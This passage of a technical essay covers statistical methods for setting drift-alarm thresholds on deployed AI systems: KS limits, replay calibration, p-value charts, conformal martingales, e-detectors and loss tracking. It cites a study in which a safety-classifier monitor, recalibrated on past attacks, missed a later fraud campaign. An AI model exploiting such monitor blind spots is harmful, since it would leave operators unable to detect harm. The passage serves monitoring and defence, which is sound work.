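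The model also assumes that the drift stops costing money as soon as the alarm sounds. If a re-audit and repair take two weeks, another 3,500 graded responses pass in the meantime, about forty times the detection delay in the example. This doesn't affect the best ARL0, because drift during those two weeks costs the same whatever the threshold. But the company would save far more by working faster after an alarm than by fine-tuning the threshold.

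### Retraining and re-auditing are different decisions

A re-audit gathers evidence, so even an unnecessary one teaches the team more about its system, though it takes time and money. Retraining changes the system, so an unnecessary retraining can make it worse. Retraining also makes the old reference for outputs obsolete.

Some drift comes from data faults that retraining would build into the model. Eck and colleagues mention industrial sensors whose unit of measurement changes. If a thermometer switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the KS distance may be close to 1, and the right response is to convert the readings. A model retrained on a mixture of both units would learn a pattern that doesn't exist. Retraining also requires known outcomes, which a lender doesn't yet have for its most recent applicants.

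Frequent updates can also make a system less predictable. Rahman and Tabassum compared several policies for their credit-risk model over nine years. Recalibrating its probabilities every year reduced the average calibration error from 3.5 to 2.6 percentage points. But performance varied more from year to year than it did with no updates, probably because each correction also fitted some of the previous year's noise.

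| Policy | Retrainings | Recalibrations | Ranking ability (AUC) | Year-to-year variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0 | 0.608 | 0.032 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0 | 9 | 0.608 | 0.042 |
| Retrain every year | 9 | 0 | 0.661 | 0.031 |
| Respond to drift and performance | 1 | 2 | 0.641 | 0.029 |

AUC is 0.5 for a model that ranks borrowers at random and 1 for a model that ranks them perfectly. The policy in the last row retrained the model only once and achieved more than half the improvement that yearly retraining did. Its small advantage in stability is uncertain, because there were only nine years of data and the ranges of plausible values overlap.

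That policy's staged response is more useful than its two drift limits, which were about 0.03 and 0.05. The limits apply to a score averaged over the features, which is lower than the distance for the worst feature, so they aren't directly comparable with 0.20. Rahman and Tabassum also chose them on the same nine years on which they tested the policy, which biases the result in the policy's favor.

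Control-chart users have a similar tool. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend writing an out-of-control action plan, which lays down in advance what people should do after an alarm. For some processes it means stopping everything, and for others just paying closer attention. For an AI system, such a plan could look like this:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| D exceeds the control limit | Check the data feed, the window size and the mix of traffic, then look at the next window |
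| The change persists or affects an important group | Re-audit by labelling a fresh sample and measuring performance on it |
| The model ranks cases well but its probabilities are off | Recalibrate the probabilities |
| Performance is outside the tolerance | Retrain or restore an earlier version, and test it before release |
| Performance is still acceptable | Keep the model and consider a new reference |

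If the possible harm is severe, the team should restrict the system while it investigates.

Merkow and colleagues propose a similar sequence for hospitals. An alarm leads to an audit, the hospital repairs the model if necessary, and the team builds a new reference from the audited period. They demonstrated the last step by replacing the 2019 reference with one from late 2020, and the drift score returned to its normal range. The audit has to come first because the score would have dropped the same way if the model had still been performing badly.

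A fixed limit of 0.20 could serve in such a plan as a backstop for re-audits. When the windows and the reference sample are large, a distance above 0.20 means that the last audit covered a noticeably different population, so its average results may no longer hold. That is a fair reason to collect new evidence even if nobody has reported a problem, but it doesn't show that a retrained model would be better. The old audit may also be inadequate when the distance is below 0.20, because a small share of outputs can cause a lot of harm.

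### Regulations and standards

A team may also have to act at 0.20 because a regulator or a contract requires it. Accounts of financial and medical regulation mostly describe duties to monitor, without a universal threshold. Aldridge and Krawciw summarise SR 11-7, guidance that US banking regulators issued in 2011, as requiring independent validation of models, ongoing monitoring and analysis of outcomes. They say regulators' work on AI in finance has so far consisted largely of principles. According to Merkow and colleagues, US Food and Drug Administration guidance on AI in medical devices stresses tracking performance continuously and detecting drift early.

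Some industry guidance is closer to control-chart practice. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* advises teams to collect production data over a representative period, including busy hours and seasonal changes, and to work out how much each measure normally varies. It recommends control charts and change-point methods for detecting departures from that baseline, and leaves teams to choose the numerical limits.

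Summaries like these can't rule out that a technical annex, a supervisor's letter or a customer's contract sets a specific number. A team has to check the texts that apply to its own system, including the EU AI Act if it operates in Europe. If one of them does require action at a KS distance of 0.20, the team should also get the window size, the reference sample and the monitored variable specified, because the same threshold can produce a false alarm every week or almost no alarms, depending on those choices.

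## Setting a drift threshold from a stated error rate

Once a team has chosen an ARL0, for example by weighing false alarms against missed drift, it has to find the limit that gives that ARL0. With independent data and a known reference, the limit for an ARL0 of 370 windows is 1.82/√n. Real monitors have correlated responses, a limited reference, overlapping windows and several features, and no simple formula covers all of these at once. Statisticians have still found several ways to control the error rate, but each depends on some assumption about the data.

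### Replaying in-control data

The most general method is to run the whole monitor on in-control data and see how often it raises an alarm. For the customer-service assistant, it works as follows:

1. Collect a long record of normal traffic, including weekends and busy periods.
2. Build several thousand artificial streams by drawing complete sessions, or blocks of consecutive responses, from the record with replacement. Draw a new reference sample for each stream in the same way.
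3. Run the monitor on every stream exactly as it will run in production, with the same window length, overlap and features.
4. Adjust the limit until the average time to the first alarm equals the chosen ARL0.

A team that prefers to control the chance of any false alarm over a fixed period, such as 5% per quarter, can use Leong's method with quarter-long streams. The team sets the limit so that the largest D in a stream exceeds it in 5% of the streams.

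Thousands of streams are needed because run lengths vary so much that even 1,000 give an ARL0 estimate with a standard error of roughly 3% at best.

The remaining assumption is that future in-control traffic will resemble the record, because replaying one quiet week 4,000 times reproduces only what happened in that week.

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) calibrated a monitor this way for a safety classifier that checks a language model's answers. A small statistical model uses the classifier's internal state to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong. The monitor counts the doubtful verdicts and runs a CUSUM on the counts.

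They estimated the usual rate of doubtful verdicts from the first 2,000 items of the deployed stream, a run-in period when traffic was assumed to be normal. They then simulated 4,000 streams of 19,000 items each and allowed a 30% chance of a false alarm per stream. If false alarms arrive at a steady rate, this corresponds to an average of about 53,000 items before a false alarm (the ARL0).

The run-in estimate could be wrong, so they drew a new plausible rate for every ten simulated streams. They accepted a set of thresholds only if at most 30% of these draws produced a false alarm in one or more of their ten streams. This serves the same purpose as Gandy and Kvaløy's adjustment for an unlucky reference.

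On 90 test streams without drift, the monitor gave 14 false alarms, or 16%. It detected all 100 simulated attacks, in which a new kind of harmful request grew from 0% to 30% of traffic. In the median run, the first alarm came when the attack made up 11.5% of traffic.

Sandoval and Topcu calibrated a KS monitor of the classifier's scores on the same drift-free material. It also detected all 100 attacks, at a median attack share of 13.4%, with no false alarms. When 13.4% of the traffic has changed, the true KS distance is at most 0.134, so a fixed limit of 0.20 would not have raised an alarm at that point unless noise pushed the measured distance above it. The KS distance therefore worked well for this task once it had a suitable limit.

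Replay failed for a third monitor, which counted low-confidence items. At the 30% allowance, it raised a false alarm on all 90 streams. Low-confidence items made up 6.1% of its calibration data and 7.3% of the drift-free test traffic. An estimate of 6.1% from 2,000 items has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the gap could be partly due to chance. All 90 streams came from one underlying stream, so a single mismatch could cause false alarms on all of them. This also makes the 16% for the main monitor less certain than it would be with 90 independent streams.

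### Charts of p-values

Replay gives an accurate limit for one kind of traffic, while a p-value chart gives a weaker guarantee that holds for any pattern of dependence between windows. The team computes a p-value for each window and raises an alarm when it is α or less. The p-value must be valid, meaning that an in-control window produces a value of α or less with probability at most α.

Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Statistical process control via p-values*, proved that every such chart has

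ARL0 ≥ 1/(2α) + 1/2

Each window has at most an α chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in the first m windows is at most mα, whether or not the windows are independent. The chance of getting through m windows without a false alarm is therefore at least 1 − mα. Summing 1 − mα from m = 0 until it reaches zero gives the bound.

Some processes reach the bound. Suppose the p-values are linked so that exactly one of the first 370 windows gives a false alarm, and each window is equally likely to be the one. Each window then has a false-alarm probability of 1 in 370, but the average wait for the false alarm is only 185.5 windows.

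The bound doubles to 1/α if the p-values are also conditionally valid, so that the chance of a value of α or less never exceeds α, whatever the earlier windows looked like. Separate windows of independent data meet this condition when the reference distribution is known. They do not meet it when the team compares every window with the same finite reference sample, because an unlucky reference lowers the p-values of all of them. (One passage of Nguyen and Wang's paper counts this design as conditionally valid, but a later example correctly treats it as an exception.)

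Relying on the weaker bound raises the KS limit only slightly. To guarantee an ARL0 of 370 windows, the team has to lower α from 0.0027 to 0.00135. With a known reference, this raises the limit from 1.82/√n to 1.91/√n, or from 0.20 to 0.21 for windows of 83 responses.

The guarantee holds on average over all the references a team might have drawn. Nguyen and Wang simulated KS charts with references of 100 observations and windows of 90 to 110. At α = 0.01, the average time to a false alarm was 1,664 windows, far above the guaranteed minimum of 50.5. But the standard deviation of the run lengths was nearly twice that average, so a few very long runs had raised it, as in Quesenberry's simulations. The bound mα on the chance of a false alarm in the first m windows is more useful to a single team, because very long runs cannot inflate it.

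Nguyen and Wang also took weighted running averages of the p-values to accumulate evidence across windows. An average of valid p-values is not always valid, so they multiplied it by a correction factor. With samples of about 50 and α = 0.05, the ordinary KS chart gave a false alarm every 86 windows and detected a half-sigma shift after about 3. One averaged version gave a false alarm every 2,005 windows and detected the shift after about 6. This looks like a good tradeoff, but each figure comes from only 100 runs and has a large margin of error.

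The bound does not help with autocorrelation inside a window, which makes the ordinary KS p-value too small. A team can replace it with a rank. It computes D for N in-control windows, counts how many are at least as large as the new window's D, and uses

p = (1 + count) / (N + 1)

This p-value is valid if the new window is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This is a reasonable approximation when the gaps between windows are much longer than the correlation lasts. With N in-control windows, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so an alarm at 0.0027 requires at least 370 windows, or about 31,000 responses at 83 per window. These windows have to be separate from the reference sample, because a reference fits the data it came from unusually well.

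### Conformal test martingales

The same ranking idea works on single responses, without windows. Each new response gets a conformal p-value based on how its strangeness ranks among all the responses so far. The team can choose any measure of strangeness, such as a low grade. If ties are broken at random and the responses are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. Small p-values become more common after the assistant gets worse.

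A conformal test martingale turns the p-values into evidence through a betting game. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets that small p-values will be more common than they should be. After each response, the gambler's money is multiplied by a factor such as

1.5 − p

The factor is 1.4 for p = 0.1 and 0.6 for p = 0.9. It averages exactly 1 while the process is in control, so the game is fair. Ten p-values of 0.1 in a row would multiply the money by about 29.

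Ville's inequality states that a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c times the starting amount. A monitor that starts with $1 and raises an alarm at $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the team runs it and however often they check it. The team does not need to know the in-control distribution, because the p-values depend only on ranks.

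This protection makes late changes hard to detect. In a fair game, the average amount of money across all gamblers stays the same, but most gamblers slowly lose. With the factor 1.5 − p, the typical gambler has about 1% of the starting money left after 100 in-control responses, and must win back the loss after a change before an alarm can sound. Practical versions spread the money over several bets and sometimes switch between them, but the problem remains.

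The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, named after two statisticians who studied it in the 1960s, solves this by sending in a new gambler with one dollar before every response. If R is the total money of all the gamblers, then

R_t = (R_{t−1} + 1) · (1.5 − p_t)

and the alarm sounds when R reaches c. One dollar enters the game per response, and the game is fair, so the expected total at the alarm equals the expected number of responses until then. The total at the alarm is at least c. It follows that ARL0 ≥ c. A team that wants an average of at least 32,000 responses between false alarms sets c to 32,000 and needs no simulation.

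### WATCH

An ordinary conformal martingale reacts to any lasting change, including harmless ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) modifies it for models that predict an outcome from inputs. When the mix of inputs changes, the method estimates how much more or less common each kind of input has become and reweights the old data to match. It then ranks each new case against similar old cases. The martingale grows large only if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, or if the new inputs are too unfamiliar for reweighting to account for.

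In an experiment with medical spending data, the mix of patients changed after 500 of 3,000 cases. The model's 90% prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, so the change did no harm. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, while WATCH narrowed the intervals and raised none. Another experiment used small photographs with increasing brightness distortion. The ordinary martingale reacted to the mildest level, when more than half of the photographs were still clean, while WATCH reacted only when the distortion was severe and 30% were clean.

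WATCH runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. If the main martingale raises an alarm while the second stays low, it is likely that the inputs look the same and their relation to the outcome has changed. This helps in choosing a response, since a faulty data feed and a change in patients' behaviour need different fixes.

Early versions of the paper claimed that the reweighted p-values are independent under more general conditions than they are. Prinster and colleagues later published a counterexample and added the missing condition that, given the collection of past values, the next observation must not depend on their order. They say their experiments already met this condition.

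### Where exchangeability fails

That condition and ordinary exchangeability both rule out autocorrelation. Even if the assistant's scores are in control, they aren't exchangeable when each has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one. Shuffling the scores would destroy that correlation, so the orderings aren't all equally likely.

A gambler can make money from this by always betting that the next p-value will fall on the same side of 0.5 as the last. The bet is fair if the scores are independent. But if they follow a normal AR(1) process with a correlation of 0.5, and there is a long history to rank against, the gambler's money grows by about 8% per response in a typical run and reaches $100 after about 60 responses. The alarm then goes off even though nothing has drifted, when it should have had a 1% chance of ever being false. The strategies in common use change their bets more slowly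 and would take longer to profit, but Ville's inequality no longer limits their chance of a false alarm either.

Daily cycles cause the same problem. If the assistant's scores are lower every night, the first night after launch looks like a change. A team can restore approximate exchangeability by grading one response per session, or by ranking complete days against each other. Both methods leave fewer data points, so detection takes longer.

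### E-detectors

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, showed that the argument about money entering a fair game works far beyond conformal p-values. They call a quantity M, computed from the data so far and never negative, an e-detector if

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every in-control process the team wants to allow and every rule τ for deciding when to stop. The team raises an alarm when M reaches c. At the alarm M is at least c, and its expected value is at most the expected stopping time, so ARL0 ≥ c. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure is one example.

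For the earlier case of an assistant whose failure rate rises from 5% to 10%, the team adds 1 to M after each response, then multiplies it by 2 if the response failed and by 0.947 if it passed. The multiplier averages 1 at a failure rate of 5% and less than 1 at any lower rate. An alarm at M = 10,000 therefore has an ARL0 of at least 10,000 responses as long as the failure rate stays at or below 5%, even if it varies from hour to hour.

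A CUSUM for this problem uses the logarithms of the same multipliers, 0.69 and −0.054. The CUSUM version of the e-detector replaces M + 1 with the larger of M and 1. It has the same guarantee at the same threshold but detects changes no sooner, so Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev-Roberts form when the team can't calibrate a lower threshold by other means.

They illustrated the method with the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They treated an average losing margin of at least one point as in control and looked for an improvement to an average winning margin of more than one point. No standard distribution fits these margins well, so they assumed only that no game is decided by more than 80 points. With an ARL0 of at least 1,000 games, which is more than ten seasons, the detector signaled during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

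The e-detector for failures does not require independent responses, but it does require that the chance of failure is at most 5% at every moment, given everything that has happened so far. Suppose the long-run failure rate is 5%, but failures come in bursts, so that 30% of failures are immediately followed by another. Right after a failure, the multiplier averages 1.26, which is above the limit of 1, so the guarantee no longer holds even though the long-run rate is acceptable. The team could count sessions that contain a failure instead of single responses, provided that sessions are independent of each other, or it could set the allowed rate high enough to cover the bursts.

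A team that doesn't know how far the failure rate might rise can run e-detectors designed for several rates and monitor their average, which is also an e-detector. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the approach to cases where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown and belong to the same broad class.

### Testing 0.20 as a tolerance

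The limits described so far detect departures from normal behaviour. A team with good reasons to tolerate a KS distance of up to 0.20 instead needs to know whether the evidence shows that the true distance is larger than that.

A measured distance above 0.20 isn't enough, because noise can carry it over. Massart's inequality says how much noise to allow for. With probability at least 1 − α, the distribution function of a window of n independent responses is within

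√(ln(2/α) / (2n))

of the true one at every score. With a known reference, the measured D can therefore exceed the true distance by more than this margin with probability at most α. The proper test raises an alarm when

D − √(ln(2/α) / (2n)) > 0.20

With α = 0.0027 and independent windows, the rule has an ARL0 of at least 370 windows under any kind of drift up to the tolerance, even if the system stays exactly at the edge. The inequality also works in the other direction, so if D plus the margin is below 0.20, the data show that the true distance is within the tolerance.

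| Window size n | Margin for noise | True distance is above 0.20 if D exceeds | True distance is below 0.20 if D is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

A tolerance of 0.20 is useless with 83 responses, the window size at which 0.20 works as a control limit. The team could show that the tolerance had been exceeded only if D rose above 0.40, which corresponds to a drop in the assistant's average from 70 to about 59.5. No realistic value of D could show that the assistant was within the tolerance. With 1,000 responses, the alarm would be set at 0.26, which corresponds to a drop to about 63.4, much closer to the 65 that the tolerance permits.

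When D falls between the last two columns, the evidence is inconclusive, and the team has to decide whether to act or wait by default. If an unnecessary re-audit is expensive, the team can wait until D passes the upper value. If the system could hurt people, the team may prefer to act unless D is below the lower value, or at least to collect more data immediately.

When the reference is finite, the team adds 1.22/√m, the same allowance as for a control limit. With 1,000 reference scores and windows of 1,000, this raises the alarm point from 0.26 to 0.30.

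These margins are conservative because they cover every possible shape of drift. A team that worries mainly about a general fall in quality can use replay instead. The team lowers all the scores in its replayed streams by half a standard deviation, the largest drop it will tolerate, and finds the limit that gives the chosen ARL0 for those streams. The guarantee then applies only to that kind of drift. Replay also preserves the autocorrelation in the scores, which the formula ignores.

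### Looking again as data accumulate

Testing each window separately ignores earlier evidence. A team might instead keep adding responses to one growing sample and check it every day. But the margin above is correct for one check of a sample whose size was fixed in advance. With repeated checks, the risk of at least one false alarm keeps growing.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated this with a simple average. They recomputed a standard lower bound with a 10% error rate as the sample grew to 1,000 observations. At any one sample size, the bound was wrong about 10% of the time, as intended. But the share of runs where it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

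One remedy is to divide the error rate among the looks, giving look k a share of 6/(π²k²). These shares never add up to more than 1, however many looks there are. Suppose the team accepts a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm and checks after every 83 responses. At the twelfth look it has 996 responses, and the margin is 0.068. The alarm point is then 0.27, slightly above the 0.26 for a single window of that size.

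Dividing the error rate this way is wasteful because successive looks share most of their data. The statisticians Steven Howard and Aaditya Ramdas derived time-uniform bands for the whole distribution function, which hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. A team can subtract the band's width from D instead of the single-look margin and check after every response.

A growing sample dilutes recent changes, whichever band the team uses. After a year of normal operation, a month of bad responses makes up only a thirteenth of the data. To stay sensitive, the team can start a new test at regular intervals and raise an alarm when any test does. Lorden showed that if a new test starts at every observation and each has at most an α chance of ever giving a false alarm, the ARL0 is at least 1/α observations.

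### Monitoring losses and behaviour

All of this makes the statement about D reliable, but D is still only loosely related to harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas apply the same methods to a model's average loss, such as the share of its answers that are wrong. The team chooses how large an increase it can tolerate, then proceeds as follows:

1. Measure the loss on a labelled sample from before deployment, and compute an upper bound for the true average.
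2. As labels for live cases arrive, compute a time-uniform lower bound for the average loss since deployment.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance.

If each of the two bounds has an error probability of 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee requires a loss with a known maximum and independent live cases, but the distribution of those cases may keep changing. Uncertainty about the error rate before deployment adds to the tolerance. In one of the paper's simulations, with 1,000 labelled cases from before deployment, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, an alarm therefore required proof that the live error rate was at least 7.5 points above the measured rate.

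They tried the method on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. They blurred the images, drew zigzag lines on them or moved the digits. All three changes are visible, so a test for any difference in the images could justifiably flag each of them. Moving the digits was the only change that consistently did enough harm to trigger the alarm, although it is arguably the mildest to a human eye.

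This approach requires labels, which may be expensive or arrive a year late, but the size of the harm directly affects how soon the alarm comes. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method whose expected delay is shorter when average loss rises more.

Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's method on three datasets in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. Both methods had access to the outcomes, and the tolerance was zero. The table shows the average number of cases between the change and the alarm.

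| Dataset | WATCH, 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm | Loss tracking, same guarantee | WATCH, ARL0 of 20,000 | Loss tracking, same guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the stricter guarantee, WATCH detected the shifts three to five times as fast as loss tracking. With a guarantee on ARL0 instead, the difference was small on two of the three datasets. The comparison somewhat favours WATCH, because all the shifts were harmful and the tolerance was zero, so loss tracking had no benign changes to ignore. A team that wants to tolerate small losses has a better reason to track losses directly.

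For a language model, the relevant quantity may be a behaviour, such as how toxic its answers are. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter and colleagues score the outputs of a current model and a baseline model for a given behaviour, then use a betting test to decide whether the two distributions of scores differ by more than a chosen tolerance. In case studies on toxicity and translation, a few hundred examples were enough to detect meaningful changes. The test has nearly the same purpose as the 0.20 rule, but the auditor sets the tolerance for a particular behaviour and states the false-alarm rate.

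Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, want hospitals to combine both kinds of test. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment. In their scheme, a two-sample test such as KS first checks for any change in the data. If it finds one, a second test checks whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerance based on what matters clinically. The tolerance applies to the drop in performance, so the KS test needs only an error rate. Both tests assume independent samples within each period, so a hospital with correlated records would still have to calibrate the tests.

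### When the model changes

Each of these guarantees applies to a particular system. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, study a question-answering service whose operator keeps replacing the model, the documents or the settings. The service returns a set of candidate answers, and a miss occurs when that set leaves out the correct one.

In this procedure, the operator chooses the new configuration before drawing fresh labelled questions to calibrate it. The procedure uses those questions to compute an upper bound on the new configuration's miss rate. Throughout the deployment, a hypothetical gambler bets that misses are more common than the current bound allows, and the gambler's money carries over when the model changes.

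The order matters because an operator who picks the configuration with the best calibration results is partly selecting for luck. Calibrations can also fail by chance, and if a service goes through 100 independent calibrations with a 5% error rate each, the chance that at least one is wrong exceeds 99%. Dubey and Huo therefore divide a single error budget among all the calibrations, including those the operator discards. In one simulated switch to a weaker model, with a target miss rate of 10%, fresh calibration gave a miss rate of 8.9%, while calibrating on the old model's scores gave 15.4%.

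In their tests with a 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm over the whole deployment, the alarm sounded within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful shift. It did not sound in any of the 222 runs with a harmless shift or no shift. The method needs the correct answer to every question it uses, so a service that can label only a sample of its traffic will detect changes more slowly.

Recalibration can also make a monitor miss new attacks. Sandoval and Topcu updated the reference after each repair to include the attack that the system had just learned to handle. In one test, attack material made up more than half of the reference after four rounds. The fifth attack, a fraud campaign, raised no alarm because it no longer changed the monitored counts. The operator could not tell from the lack of an alarm whether the campaign was doing harm.

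### A procedure for setting the threshold

1. Name the harm, such as wrong answers that cost a customer money, and choose the measurement that follows it most closely. Use D if labels are unavailable or the form of the drift is unknown. Count rare, serious failures separately.
2. Decide how much of that harm is tolerable, and translate it into the units of the monitor. If no one can justify a tolerance for D, use a control limit instead.
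3. Choose the ARL0 for each action from its costs. If several features or groups can each raise an alarm, choose it for the monitor as a whole.
4. Draw the reference from approved traffic that the model did not train on. Include the normal cycles, and record the sample size, window length and sampling method.
5. Calibrate by replay, keeping sessions intact. Use a p-value chart, a conformal martingale or an e-detector where its assumption is believable and a guaranteed minimum matters more than an exact ARL0.
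6. Run the finished monitor on in-control data that played no part in the calibration. With a target of 370 windows and 370 separate windows to test, one false alarm is expected and four or more would be strong evidence that the limit is too low. Showing with 95% confidence that the ARL0 is at least 370 takes about 1,100 independent windows without an alarm. Then inject the smallest harmful drift and check how long detection takes.
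7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 after every change to the model, its instructions, the automatic grader or the sampling method.
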